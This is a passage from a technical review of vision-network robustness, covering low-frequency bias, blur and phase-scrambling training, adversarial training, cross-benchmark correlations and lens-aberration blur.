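The losses at reduced contrast are far larger than on CIFAR-10. The transformer's accuracy on high-pass-filtered pictures also fell by almost half, as expected if adversarial training made it rely less on fine detail. But neither network improved on low-pass-filtered pictures, and both got worse on noisy ones, even though most of that noise's energy is at high frequencies. Adversarial training seems to have reduced these networks' use of high frequencies without improving their use of low ones.

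The effect of adversarial training on frequency reliance depended slightly on the type of attack used. Gavrikov and colleagues found that networks trained against L-infinity attacks did better on high-pass-filtered pictures, while those trained against L2 attacks did better on low-pass-filtered ones. A wide ResNet-50 scored 31% on high-pass-filtered pictures after L-infinity training and 28% after L2 training. On low-pass-filtered pictures, the scores were 38% and 41%, respectively.

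### Brain recordings and built-in blur

Adversarial training changes so much about a network that the effect of frequency is hard to isolate. Neuroscientists have studied another kind of training, in which networks learn to resemble the brain's responses to pictures. Earlier work found that this made networks more robust, and Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* that a bias toward low frequencies was partly responsible.

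They studied two such networks. The first, a ResNet-18, was trained to classify grayscale CIFAR-10 images and to represent images as similar when neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice responded to them similarly. The second, a VGG-19, was trained to classify grayscale Tiny ImageNet images and to predict responses in the V1 of monkeys. Both were more accurate than ordinary networks on common corruptions, especially noise, and slightly less accurate on clean images.

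Li and colleagues then searched for the smallest perturbation that made the network assign each picture to a randomly chosen wrong class. They also combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another, and moved the cutoff between them until the network was equally likely to choose either label. A lower value for this cutoff, the crossover, means the network needs less of the low-frequency picture to prefer its label. The table gives the crossover as a fraction of the highest horizontal or vertical frequency in the picture.

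| | Mean smallest attack | Frequency below which half the attack's power lies, cycles per pixel | Crossover in hybrid pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 1.3/255 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-18 with mouse data | 3.1/255 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| VGG-19, ordinary | 1.9/255 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| VGG-19 with monkey data | 2.6/255 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Training with the mouse data more than doubled the size of the smallest successful attack and clearly moved the network towards low frequencies. Training with the monkey data made the smallest successful attack 37% larger, but the attack's spectrum hardly changed and the hybrid test showed only a modest change. A frequency shift therefore seems a poor explanation for the robustness gained from the monkey data. Li and colleagues suggest that monkey V1 also encodes robust features that are not low-frequency.

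The difference between the species makes sense because mouse neurons prefer very coarse patterns and the pictures filled a large part of the animals' view. Li and colleagues calculate that the preferred frequency was about 2.7 cycles per image for the mice and 16.3 for the monkeys.

To test the frequency explanation without brain data, they put a fixed Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 1.5$ pixels in front of a ResNet-18 and trained it on CIFAR-10. On a 32-pixel image, this blur halves the amplitude at 4 cycles per image and reduces it to 6% at 8 cycles. Clean accuracy was about 90%. The network resisted larger adversarial perturbations than ordinary networks and was more accurate on corrupted images. The attacks could use gradients computed through the blur, so the robustness was not due to hidden gradients.

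Two differences could explain why this seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' result that a network trained on low-pass-filtered pictures was almost never right under PGD. First, their network had no filter in front of it during the attack, so the attacker could still use high frequencies. Second, the studies measured robustness differently. A network whose smallest successful attack grew from 1.3/255 to 3.1/255, like the one with mouse data, is meaningfully more robust, but it would still fail on nearly every picture at the 8/255 limit Huang and colleagues used.

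When Li and colleagues varied the blur's $\sigma$ between 1 and 3 pixels, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures was highest at intermediate values and lower with more blur. They found a similar optimum on ImageNet, but frequency preference predicted the accuracy of other robust networks less well there. Two adversarially trained networks had lower crossovers than an ordinary one but did worse on ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues attribute this to the adversarially trained networks' low accuracy on clean images, and add that some robust features of larger photographs may not be low-frequency.

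### Training on blurred pictures

Putting a blur in front of a network removes fine detail from every picture. Mixing blurred pictures into the training set is milder, because the network can still use fine detail when it is there. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight convolutional networks on grey ImageNet pictures in three ways. Standard training used only clear pictures. In weak-blur training, 69% of the pictures were clear and most of the others had a blur width ($\sigma$) of 1 or 2 pixels, roughly matching how often things look out of focus in everyday life. Strong-blur training used $\sigma$ values of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels equally often.

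Blur training changed the networks' frequency preferences as intended. When Jang and Tong showed them striped patterns, units in the strong-blur networks responded most to the lowest frequencies, while units in the standard networks responded most to much higher ones. Strong-blur networks also classified pictures by shape in over 60% of cases where shape and texture conflicted.

Strong-blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of the 19 kinds of degradation in an extended version of ImageNet-C. The networks were far more accurate on images with Gaussian, shot, impulse or speckle noise, although they had never trained on noise. This is good evidence that a preference for lower frequencies protects against noise. But the training did not help against fog, snow, frost or reduced contrast. Yin and colleagues had found the same limit with other methods.

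Strong-blur training improved accuracy under attack only slightly. Under PGD with an L-infinity limit of 0.001, accuracy rose from 13.6% with standard training to 19.6% with strong-blur training. With an L2 limit of 1, it rose from 4.5% to 12.0%. Both differences were highly significant because the results were consistent across the eight architectures. However, the L-infinity attack was weak, since a limit of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level, or one sixteenth of the common 4/255. The results do not suggest that blur training gives useful protection against attacks of ordinary strength.

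In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) found that networks trained on a mixture of sharp and blurred pictures tolerated a wide range of blur, but recognised global shape little or no better than before. Jang and Tong attribute the difference from their own result to the strength of the blur, since their networks trained on weak blur also gained only a little shape bias.

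*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (Shah, Kashaf and Raj, 2023) provides the clearest test of blur against attacks, because it combines blur with other components and then removes them one at a time. Its method, R-Blur, imitates human vision, which is sharp and colourful only near the point where the eye is looking. R-Blur adds noise to a picture, then blurs it and drains its colour increasingly with distance from a chosen point. The network processes every picture this way in training and testing, and at test time it combines its answers for five points.

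The table shows accuracy on a ten-class set of photographs, under an attack with an L-infinity limit of 0.008, or about 2/255.

| Version | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Blur | 89% | 44% |
| R-Blur without noise | 90% | 11% |
| R-Blur without blur | 87% | 17% |
| Uniform blur and noise | 85% | 36% |
| Noise only | 91% | 30% |
| Uniform blur only | 88% | 5% |

An ordinary network scored 0% under this attack. The uniform blur had $\sigma = 10.5$ pixels, which halves the amplitude at 4 cycles per image on a 224-pixel picture. A network behind this blur has to rely on very low frequencies. It classified 88% of clean pictures correctly, but only 5% of attacked ones. On full ImageNet, uniform blur gave 1% accuracy at half that attack limit.

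Training with noise improved robustness much more than blur did, and the full R-Blur method improved it more than either. So R-Blur's robustness cannot be attributed mainly to reliance on low frequencies, even though blur is its most visible feature. Averaged over several attack strengths on ImageNet, R-Blur's accuracy was 17%, compared with 44% for adversarial training. On common corruptions, R-Blur reached 39% and adversarial training 34%, but R-Blur's accuracy on clean images was 10 points below an ordinary network's.

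### Robustness and attack spectra in neurally guided networks

Most of these experiments examined low frequencies in general. Shao and colleagues asked whether the benefit comes from the lowest frequencies or from the middle band that people use to recognise objects (the "human channel"). Earlier work had not separated the two because its blurs let part of the middle band through.

The experiment started with networks that a previous study had trained to classify pictures while matching human brain activity. In each network, the last layer before the classification had to resemble responses from one of seven visual regions, from V1 up to a high-level area called TO. The networks guided by higher regions were more robust to adversarial attacks. Three control networks used random signals or brain responses to the wrong pictures, and an unguided network served as the baseline.

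Shao and colleagues attacked every network with PGD and calculated the share of the perturbation's energy in each octave. They then compared changes in these shares with changes in robustness across the ten guided and control networks.

| Band, cycles per image | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The profiles looked much the same under L2 attacks, one-step attacks and other perturbation limits, so the sign step in PGD probably does not cause them. On its own, the 0.98 would suggest that relying on the human channel makes networks robust.

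There are reasons to interpret the correlations cautiously even before considering any intervention. The shares in all bands add up to 100%, so a rise in one band requires a fall in another, and the correlations are not independent findings. There are also only ten networks, and most of them form a sequence from lower to higher brain regions. Anything that changes steadily along that sequence will have a high rank correlation with robustness, whether or not it affects robustness.

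### Phase scrambling

Shao and colleagues tested for a cause by training new networks to prefer particular frequency bands. Their method, phase scrambling, keeps the strength of every wave in a picture but randomly shifts the waves outside the chosen band. Edges and outlines depend on waves lining up, so the shifted waves no longer carry recognisable structure.

Write $\phi$ for the phase of a wave and $\phi_r$ for a random phase. A mask $M$ is 1 where the picture should stay intact and 0 where scrambling should be complete. The new phase is the angle of a mixture of the two,

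$$\phi' = \arg\!\left(M e^{i\phi} + (1-M)\,e^{i\phi_r}\right),$$

and the new picture combines $\phi'$ with the original amplitudes.

Scrambling should influence a network more than filtering does. Filtering removes some frequencies from some images, but the network can still use those frequencies in the rest. Scrambling fills them with misleading content, so relying on them leads to errors. When Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with filters, the networks' frequency preferences shifted less precisely and robustness did not improve.

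The main experiment used ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on 50 ImageNet classes. Scrambled pictures replaced 30% of the training pictures in the weak condition and 50% in the strong condition. Each condition had five networks with different random starting weights (seeds) to show how much of a difference could be due to chance. None of the test pictures were scrambled. The robustness score was the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength, for PGD limits from 1/255 to 7/255.

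There were four masks:

- The human-channel mask kept a band about one octave wide in the middle of the spectrum.
- The extreme low-frequency mask kept waves below 3.5 cycles per image.
- A mask with the shape of a 1.5-pixel Gaussian blur kept low frequencies and part of the human channel.
- A mixed mask used several blur widths, copied from Jang and Tong.

The first mask lowered robustness, and the 50% dose lowered it more than the 30% dose, although this mask should have helped most if the human channel were the cause of robustness. The attack spectra showed that the networks had shifted towards the intended band. Training with the first two masks on different pictures also left networks less robust than the baseline, even though their spectra resembled those of the neurally guided networks.

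The low-frequency masks had little effect. Shao and colleagues describe the robustness of these networks as comparable to the baseline or slightly better in one part of their paper, and as comparable or lower in another, so any gain must have been small.

The reverse experiment scrambled only the band of interest. Scrambling the human channel reduced robustness, but scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cycles reduced it more. This suggests that low frequencies contribute to robustness, even if emphasising them adds little to what a normally trained network already has.

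The difficulty of the training pictures alone probably doesn't explain why the human-channel networks did badly. Scrambling did affect most of each picture, since a single octave holds only about 15% of the energy between 1 and 112 cycles per image in a photograph that follows the $1/f^2$ law. But the extreme low-frequency pictures were probably at least as hard to classify, and training on them did not have the same effect.

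### How large the low-frequency gain is

Because the neurally guided networks had started from pretrained weights, Shao and colleagues made the comparison fairer by training further low-frequency networks from pretrained weights. With the extreme low-frequency mask, the network's attack spectrum shifted about twice as far as those of the guided networks, but the network was no more robust than any of them. With the mixed mask, the spectrum shifted up to four times as far as those of the guided networks, and the network was about as robust as the one guided by a region called LO.

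Shao and colleagues call these gains modest, which is fair for the first network but may understate the gain for the second. They report that robustness rises with the level of the region, and LO is sixth in their list of seven regions. If the list runs from lowest to highest level, the mixed mask produced more robustness than most of the brain regions did.

The comparison does show that the guided networks must have become robust by some means other than a strong preference for low frequencies, because the LO-guided network reached the same robustness with hardly any shift towards them. Such a preference might still be one way to get a moderate gain in robustness.

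The frequency-trained networks also did not become much more brain-like. Shao and colleagues measured how similarly each network represented different pictures in a set of 1,000, then compared these similarities with those in one person's brain activity. Most of the frequency-trained networks, including those trained on both the human channel and the lowest frequencies, matched the brain about as well as the baseline did. The researchers suggest that neural guidance changes how a network arranges categories internally, and that the frequency shift is a side effect.

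These experiments were limited to one architecture and 50 classes, and they changed frequency preferences only through the training images. Neurons within even a small part of the visual cortex prefer different frequencies, and a network with such a mixture built in might behave differently.

### Whether the experiment targeted the human channel

Shao and colleagues motivate their experiment by citing Subramanian and colleagues for the claim that networks which concentrate on the human channel are more robust. But that study's main result was that, among adversarially trained networks, those with wider channels resisted attacks better, a correlation that Subramanian and colleagues describe as being in the wrong direction.

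The phase-scrambling result therefore contradicts only their tentative suggestion that narrower channels might help, and is less surprising than it seems. The two groups also measured frequency use differently, one with band noise and the other with attack spectra.

The mask's frequency band is somewhat uncertain. Its formula uses cycles per image and puts the centre at 4.5 octaves. Taken literally, that is $2^{4.5}$, or about 23 cycles per image, which is below the 28-to-56 band. The original study counted octaves from 1.75 cycles per image, which puts the centre at about 40, inside the band. The second reading is more likely because the attack spectra shifted towards the intended band.

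But the later analysis of the same human data put the channel near 19 cycles per image. If that figure is right, a mask centred at 40 would have scrambled the true human channel almost completely. Repeating the experiment with a mask centred at 19 would be an easy way to test whether the choice of band matters.

### What survives of the low-frequency explanation

The experiments support the causal claim well for noise and blur. Built-in filters, blurred training pictures and brain data all shifted networks towards low frequencies and improved accuracy under high-frequency corruptions. Under fog and low contrast, the shift usually did not help and sometimes reduced accuracy. The fog-noise experiment shows that frequency content alone cannot predict the outcome for these corruptions.

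Relying on low frequencies is clearly not enough to make a network robust to adversarial attacks. The network that received images through the 10.5-pixel blur had almost nothing but low frequencies to rely on, and it still failed under a weak attack. A large shift toward low frequencies is not necessary either, as the networks guided by monkey V1 and human LO show. A preference for low frequencies contributes at most moderately to robustness.

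Much of the correlation could instead come from robustness causing the preference. The linear classifier shows how. Suppose the average pictures of two classes are $+d$ and $-d$, and that pictures in both classes vary around these averages in the same way, with power $P(f)$ at frequency $f$. If the variation is normally distributed and independent across frequencies, the most accurate classifier has weights

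$$\hat{w}(f) \propto \frac{\hat{d}(f)}{P(f)}.$$

Photographs have little power at high frequencies, so dividing by $P(f)$ makes the high-frequency weights large. This helps accuracy because small differences in fine detail can be reliable. But the average distance from a picture to the decision boundary, $w \cdot d/\|w\|$, is greatest when $\hat{w}(f) \propto \hat{d}(f)$. The classifier that is hardest to attack on average therefore omits the division and puts much more of its weight at low frequencies.

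In this example, training for robustness produces a low-frequency preference as a by-product. The example also explains why forcing the preference on a network helps only somewhat. A blur reduces the high-frequency weights but doesn't turn the remaining weights towards the most robust direction. Deep networks may behave differently. One could test this by training a deep network adversarially while penalising any shift of its gradients towards low frequencies, much as Krishnamachari and colleagues did with ordinary training. If most of the robustness remained, the low-frequency preference would be a by-product in deep networks too.

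## Comparisons across many models

Blur and band-noise tests take little compute, so it would be useful if their results predicted how a network performs on new photographs, in fog or under attack. Subramanian and colleagues found correlations across 76 networks suggesting that channel width might predict resistance to attack. But those networks differed in architecture, training data and training method, any of which could have produced the correlations.

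### Forty-eight versions of one network

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) removed differences in architecture and training data by comparing 48 unmodified ResNet-50s, all trained only on ImageNet. One followed the original recipe, 15 belonged to an adversarial-training series, 12 were trained with augmentation (altered copies of the training pictures), ten used modern training recipes, six used contrastive learning (which initially uses no labels), three were trained with stylised pictures, and one had frozen random filters.

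They measured four properties of each network, which they call biases:

- **Shape bias** comes from the cue-conflict pictures described earlier.
- **Low-frequency bias** is accuracy on low-pass-filtered pictures divided by clean accuracy, averaged over four cutoffs. On a 224-pixel picture the cutoffs are 11, 22, 33 and 44 cycles per image in each direction, so the score covers middle frequencies as well as coarse layout.
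- **High-frequency bias** is the same ratio for high-pass-filtered pictures.
- **The critical band** comes from Subramanian and colleagues' noise test, with all 50,000 validation pictures and all 1,000 categories. Gavrikov and Keuper also divided each network's accuracy by its accuracy on noiseless low-contrast pictures.

They then averaged accuracy within four groups of benchmarks. The in-distribution group contains the ImageNet validation set, a relabelled version of that set, and ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs. The robustness group contains ImageNet-C, ten further corruptions called ImageNet-C-bar, and the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. The concepts group contains artistic renditions (ImageNet-R), sketches, and stylised pictures. The last group measures accuracy under a PGD attack with an L-infinity limit of 0.5/255.

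The table gives Spearman correlations across all 48 networks. These compare rankings, so 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. A dash means the correlation was not significant at the 5% level.

| | In distribution | Robustness | Concepts | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | −0.76 | −0.53 | – | 0.47 |
| Low-frequency bias | – | – | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| High-frequency bias | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
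| Critical bandwidth | −0.72 | −0.76 | −0.31 | 0.49 |
| Critical centre frequency | – | – | – | – |
| Peak noise sensitivity | 0.30 | – | – | −0.43 |

(The paper's discussion of bandwidth gives some of the signs the other way round, but the individual networks' scores agree with the table.)

Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that no single bias explains generalisation overall. The table supports this, since every bias that correlates positively with accuracy under PGD correlates negatively or weakly with most other benchmarks. Accuracy on low-pass-filtered pictures, the closest measure here to a blur test, predicts resistance to PGD fairly well but has no significant correlation with accuracy on corrupted pictures. It also doesn't reliably identify a preference for shape. A network trained only on stylised pictures had a higher shape bias than the original ResNet-50 (0.81 against 0.21) but a lower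 low-frequency bias (0.56 against 0.63).

The high-frequency result is weaker than a correlation of 0.79 suggests. On high-pass-filtered images, 42 of the 48 networks kept 2% or less of their clean accuracy. A rank correlation gives full weight to the order of these tiny scores, even though nearly all the networks failed the test.

The critical-band measurements are also coarse. Thirteen networks have the same fitted bandwidth and centre frequency, and most have a peak sensitivity of 1.00. Poor measurement may therefore explain the lack of any correlation with centre frequency.

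Adversarial training still seems to widen the channel when accuracy is normalised, which eases the earlier doubt. Bandwidth rose from 5.7 octaves for the network in the series trained without attacks to between 7.4 and 10.5 octaves for those with the strongest adversarial training. The noise bands cover only seven octaves, so the largest values mean little more than that a network is sensitive across the whole tested range.

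### What holding the architecture fixed leaves open

Using only ResNet-50s rules out architecture as a common cause of narrower channels and better robustness, and excluding networks trained on extra data rules out that data as another. The results therefore apply mainly to ResNet-50, although Gavrikov and Keuper found similar patterns in a smaller set of vision transformers.

The training methods still differ in many ways, since a modern recipe can change the length of training, the loss and the augmentation together. Clean accuracy also ranges from 54.5% to 80.3%. The 48 networks are not independent evidence, because the 15 in the adversarial-training series share every setting except the attack. Within this series, low-frequency bias rises and clean accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger, so the two have a correlation of −0.99. Adding more networks to the series would make this correlation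 look more certain without showing that low-frequency bias lowers accuracy.

Clusters like this can reverse a correlation. High-frequency bias correlates with accuracy under PGD at −0.59 within the adversarially trained series and at +0.53 among the other 33 networks. Pooling them gives −0.40, which would mislead anyone choosing among ordinarily trained networks. Low-frequency bias correlates with the robustness group at −0.91 within the adversarially trained series and at +0.48 among the others, but pooling them gives no significant correlation.

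### Clean accuracy as a common cause

A network that is better at recognising objects will usually do better on altered pictures too. Any two tests will therefore tend to correlate, even if neither reveals anything specific about the other. Six invented networks show how strong this effect can be:

| Network | Clean | Blurred pictures | New photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 42% | 32% |
| B | 60% | 38% | 28% |
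| C | 70% | 52% | 40% |
| D | 70% | 48% | 40% |
| E | 80% | 62% | 48% |
| F | 80% | 58% | 52% |

Accuracy on blurred pictures correlates with accuracy on new photographs at 0.95. But among networks with equal clean accuracy, being better under blur is an advantage on new photographs in the first pair, makes no difference in the second and is a disadvantage in the third. The partial correlation expresses this as a single number. If $x$ and $y$ are the two test scores and $z$ is clean accuracy,

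$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

Here $r_{xz} = 0.97$ and $r_{yz} = 0.98$. Their product is 0.95, so the numerator is zero and the blur test adds no predictive information beyond clean accuracy.

The same formula gives a rough correction for the 48 networks. It requires the correlation between the in-distribution and robustness groups, which is assumed here to be 0.8 because ImageNet accuracy correlates at 0.78 with ImageNet-C and 0.85 with ImageNet-C-bar. Controlling for in-distribution accuracy changes the correlation between shape bias and robustness from −0.53 to about +0.2. The correlation with robustness shrinks from −0.76 to about −0.4 for critical bandwidth, and from 0.79 to about 0.6 for high-frequency bias. So the apparent harm from shape bias could come entirely from the lower clean accuracy of shape-biased networks, while the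 other two associations are weaker but remain.

Controlling for clean accuracy can be a mistake. If relying on shape makes a network worse at recognising objects in general, it harms robustness partly by lowering clean accuracy, and the correction hides that part of the harm. Correlations alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which shape reliance and low robustness share a common cause.

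### From corruptions to natural shifts

Corruption benchmarks would be most valuable if they predicted accuracy on photographs that differ naturally from the training set. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) tested for this link in 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. It fitted the usual relationship between accuracy on clean and shifted images, and defined effective robustness as how far a model lies above that fit. Models that were robust to synthetic changes often had little or no effective robustness to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception to the generally poor results, and it helped in several cases.

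Gavrikov and Keuper report correlations between benchmarks for their 48 networks, so a similar check is possible there. The last column below shows the partial correlations calculated from those they report.

| Benchmark | Correlation with clean accuracy | Correlation with ImageNet-C | The latter, controlling for clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 0.99 | 0.80 | roughly 0.2 to 0.5 |
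| Difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Renditions (ImageNet-R) | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Sketches | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

Clean accuracy predicts ImageNet-V2 accuracy so well that a corruption test can add little, and rounding in the published correlations affects the estimate, so the first result is given as a range. ImageNet-C also adds almost nothing to clean accuracy as a predictor of performance on ImageNet-A. It is more informative about renditions and sketches, perhaps because augmentations that help with corruptions also make networks less dependent on photographic texture.

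Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, found a case where the two kinds of test ranked training methods differently. Ponnock trained small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes in three ways. Some were trained from scratch, and some were fine-tuned from a teacher network's weights. The third group, the "distilled" models, started from random weights but learned to copy the teacher's attention maps, which record how much each patch of a picture draws on every other patch.

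Ponnock defines "effective robustness" as accuracy on the shifted pictures divided by clean accuracy, a simpler measure than the one Taori and colleagues use. The natural-shift column averages ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2 and sketches.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Ratio, natural shifts | Ratio, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 89% | 0.49–0.50 | 0.755 |
| Distilled, full schedule | 88–89% | 0.49 | 0.707–0.712 |
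| From scratch | 85% | 0.42 | 0.722 |

On natural shifts, the distilled networks kept 7 percentage points more of their clean accuracy than those trained from scratch, but on ImageNet-C they kept slightly less. The ImageNet-C comparison uses only one fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch, and Ponnock does not base any main conclusion on it.

The disagreement also depends on dividing by clean accuracy. Multiplying the ratios by clean accuracy gives ImageNet-C accuracies of about 67% for the fine-tuned network, 62–63% for the distilled ones and 61% for the one trained from scratch, the same ranking as on natural shifts. The ratio would have misled someone using it to measure robustness separately from general ability, but accuracy on corrupted pictures would not have misled someone using it to choose a network.

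Training length also matters. An early-stopping rule ended one distilled run after 145 epochs (passes through the training pictures), with an ImageNet-C ratio of 0.645. Completing all 300 epochs raised the ratio to 0.707, a larger change than the gap between the distilled and from-scratch networks. Across 15 distilled runs, including some with an added penalty on the attention maps, the natural-shift ratio rose with training time (correlation 0.98). But when Ponnock measured height above a fitted baseline instead, the trend became negative. Any claim that robustness improved "after controlling for clean accuracy" should therefore include the method used to control for it.

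### Whether attacks and corruptions agree

In the 48-network study, accuracy under PGD had no significant correlation with accuracy on ImageNet-C. The best network on ImageNet-C, trained with the augmentation methods DeepAugment and AugMix, scored 60% there and 40% under PGD. The best network under PGD, adversarially trained with a limit of 1/255, scored 66% under PGD but only 39% on ImageNet-C.

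The attack was deliberately weak so that ordinary networks would keep some accuracy, and this affects the ranking. The network trained at 8/255 fell only from 54.5% to 52.6% under attack, but it ranked below the one trained at 1/255, which fell from 72.0% to 66.4%. An attack at 8/255 would probably reverse their order. The reported step size was also four times the perturbation limit, so every update pushed each pixel to one end of its permitted range. Smaller steps might have found more errors.

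*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) used the more common limit of 8/255 and compared full adversarial training of a pretrained vision transformer with two methods that train fewer parameters. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. SAFT, which the paper introduces, updates only the weights with the largest gradients under attack, here about 4% of the total.

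| Training | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | Share of clean accuracy lost to corruption | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 86.8% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Full adversarial | 85.0% | 76.2% | 10.5% | 43.6% |
| SAFT | 82.6% | 74.0% | 10.4% | 44.4% |
| LoRA | 79.5% | 70.7% | 11.0% | 41.6% |

The four networks rank in the same order on CIFAR-10-C as on clean images. Each lost about a tenth of its clean accuracy on the corrupted images, so the corruption scores reveal very little about the effects of training beyond its effect on clean accuracy. Under PGD, SAFT ranks first and the ordinary network last.

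The near tie in relative losses does not hold on other datasets. On CIFAR-100-C, the ordinary network lost 20% of its clean accuracy and the adversarially trained ones lost about 17%. On the corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet, the ordinary network lost 36% and the adversarially trained ones lost 52–55%. Adversarial training can therefore seem to help or hurt with corruptions depending on the dataset, even with the same architecture and training methods.

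The attack scores have a different weakness, which is that they can fail to distinguish ordinary networks from one another. Wang and colleagues also tested two other ordinary transformers on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy across the three ranged from 87% to 96%, but all three scored exactly 0% under every attack. When ordinary networks all score 0%, a correlation between attack accuracy and corruption accuracy will mostly reflect the gap between ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

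### Robust encoders in multimodal models

The rankings differ more sharply in Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. The study placed different vision encoders in LLaVA, a model that describes pictures by passing an encoder's output to a language model. FARE is a version of CLIP fine-tuned to resist attacks while staying close to the original. AdvXL-G and AdvXLCLIP-L were adversarially trained on a very large collection of pictures and captions.

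The first two columns below give CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match those written by people. The attack was an ensemble of strong gradient attacks at 8/255. The remaining columns give the percentage of the score lost between a corruption's mildest and most severe levels.

| Encoder | Clean | Under attack | Fog | Low contrast | Defocus blur | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
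| CLIP | 121 | 2 | 14% | 31% | 27% | 34% |
| FARE | 109 | 18 | 84% | 94% | 61% | 56% |
| AdvXL-G | 108 | 45 | 57% | 96% | 46% | 28% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120 | 53 | 61% | 95% | 47% | 31% |

CLIP was by far the worst under attack, but its performance dropped the least on nine of the 15 corruptions, including fog, low contrast and defocus blur. Malik and colleagues emphasise that the two AdvXL encoders beat the other adversarially trained ones on corruptions. This is broadly true, but plain CLIP did better on average than either AdvXL encoder.

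The robust encoders failed almost completely at low contrast, which fits the earlier results for adversarially trained ImageNet networks. All three also lost much more than CLIP did under blur, which fits less well with the idea that adversarial training protects against high-frequency corruptions.

These percentages measure the loss from the mildest corruption, not from clean pictures, so an encoder that had already lost much of its score at the mildest level could show a small loss. The actual scores at each level would show whether CLIP also produced the best captions in dense fog.

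Some research on "adversarial robustness" includes no gradient attack, so it cannot be used to compare blur and noise with adversarial attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Its six categories of "attack" include ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, random perturbations and geometric masks, all of which are the same for every model. Of the images a model had classified correctly, the share it got wrong after they were changed fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size.

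These results measure average-case robustness. The two slopes may partly describe the same trend, since data and model size correlate at 0.59. The lowest failure rate, 10.3%, belonged to a DINOv2 model whose training set was far smaller than the largest ones. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this to careful selection of the training images. Running PGD on the same 36 models would show whether the pattern extends to worst-case attacks, although many of the models might fall to near-zero accuracy.

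### Corruptions that resemble the training pictures

A network can also score well because its training included something similar to the test. In the 48-network study, PixMix, an augmentation that blends training pictures with other images, gave 53.0% on ImageNet-C and 59.5% on ImageNet-C-bar, while DeepAugment with AugMix gave 59.5% and 51.3%. Both benchmarks are meant to measure robustness to common corruptions, but the order of the two methods reverses between them, probably because each augmentation resembles a different set of corruptions.

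The match between training and benchmark is more obvious for stylised pictures. Two networks whose training included stylised pictures throughout scored 91% on the stylised benchmark, compared with 37% for the original ResNet-50. This gave them the two highest averages in the concepts group, at about 54%. On renditions and sketches alone, they averaged 35–36%, below the 40% of DeepAugment with AugMix. Any correlation between shape bias and accuracy in the concepts group therefore depends partly on including a benchmark that matches some of the networks' training.

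PGD accuracy has the same problem when the compared networks were trained against PGD. For corruptions, a tester can leave those most similar to the test corruptions out of training, as Yin and colleagues did, or report each corruption separately. ImageNet-C-bar is a useful second test because its designers chose corruptions that look different from those in ImageNet-C. A gain that appears on only one of the two benchmarks is probably specific to that benchmark's corruptions.

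## Realistic degradation and current vision-language models

Blur in real photographs comes from lenses, movement and the camera's software, and none of these has the simple transfer function of a Gaussian. A network that does well under Gaussian blur may therefore do worse on photographs from a cheap or badly focused camera.

### Defocus and lens aberrations

A lens that is out of focus spreads each point of light into a small copy of its opening, roughly a disk. If the disk has radius $R$ pixels, its transfer function is

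$$H(f) = \frac{2J_1(2\pi R f)}{2\pi R f},$$

where $J_1$ is a Bessel function, a wave that dies away slowly. The table compares a disk of radius 4 with a Gaussian of $\sigma = 2$, which has the same overall spread, on a 224-pixel picture.

| Cycles per image | Amplitude left, Gaussian | Amplitude left, disk |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 73% | 72% |
| 28 | 29% | 18% |
| 46 | 4% | −13% |
| 56 | 0.7% | −7% |

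The disk and Gaussian blurs affect coarse structure almost identically. The disk completely removes waves at about 34 cycles per image, and above that its transfer function turns negative, so light stripes become dark and dark ones light. At 56 cycles per image, the disk leaves ten times as much amplitude as the Gaussian, but with light and dark swapped.

Real lenses also have aberrations, which are errors in how they bend light even when the focus is right. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, computed the resulting blur from the physics of the lens. Let $P$ be 1 inside the lens opening and 0 outside it, and let $W$ be the distance by which the light wave is ahead or behind at each place in the opening. A point of light with wavelength $\lambda$ then produces the blur kernel

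$$h = \left|\mathcal{F}\{P\, e^{-2\pi i W/\lambda}\}\right|^2.$$

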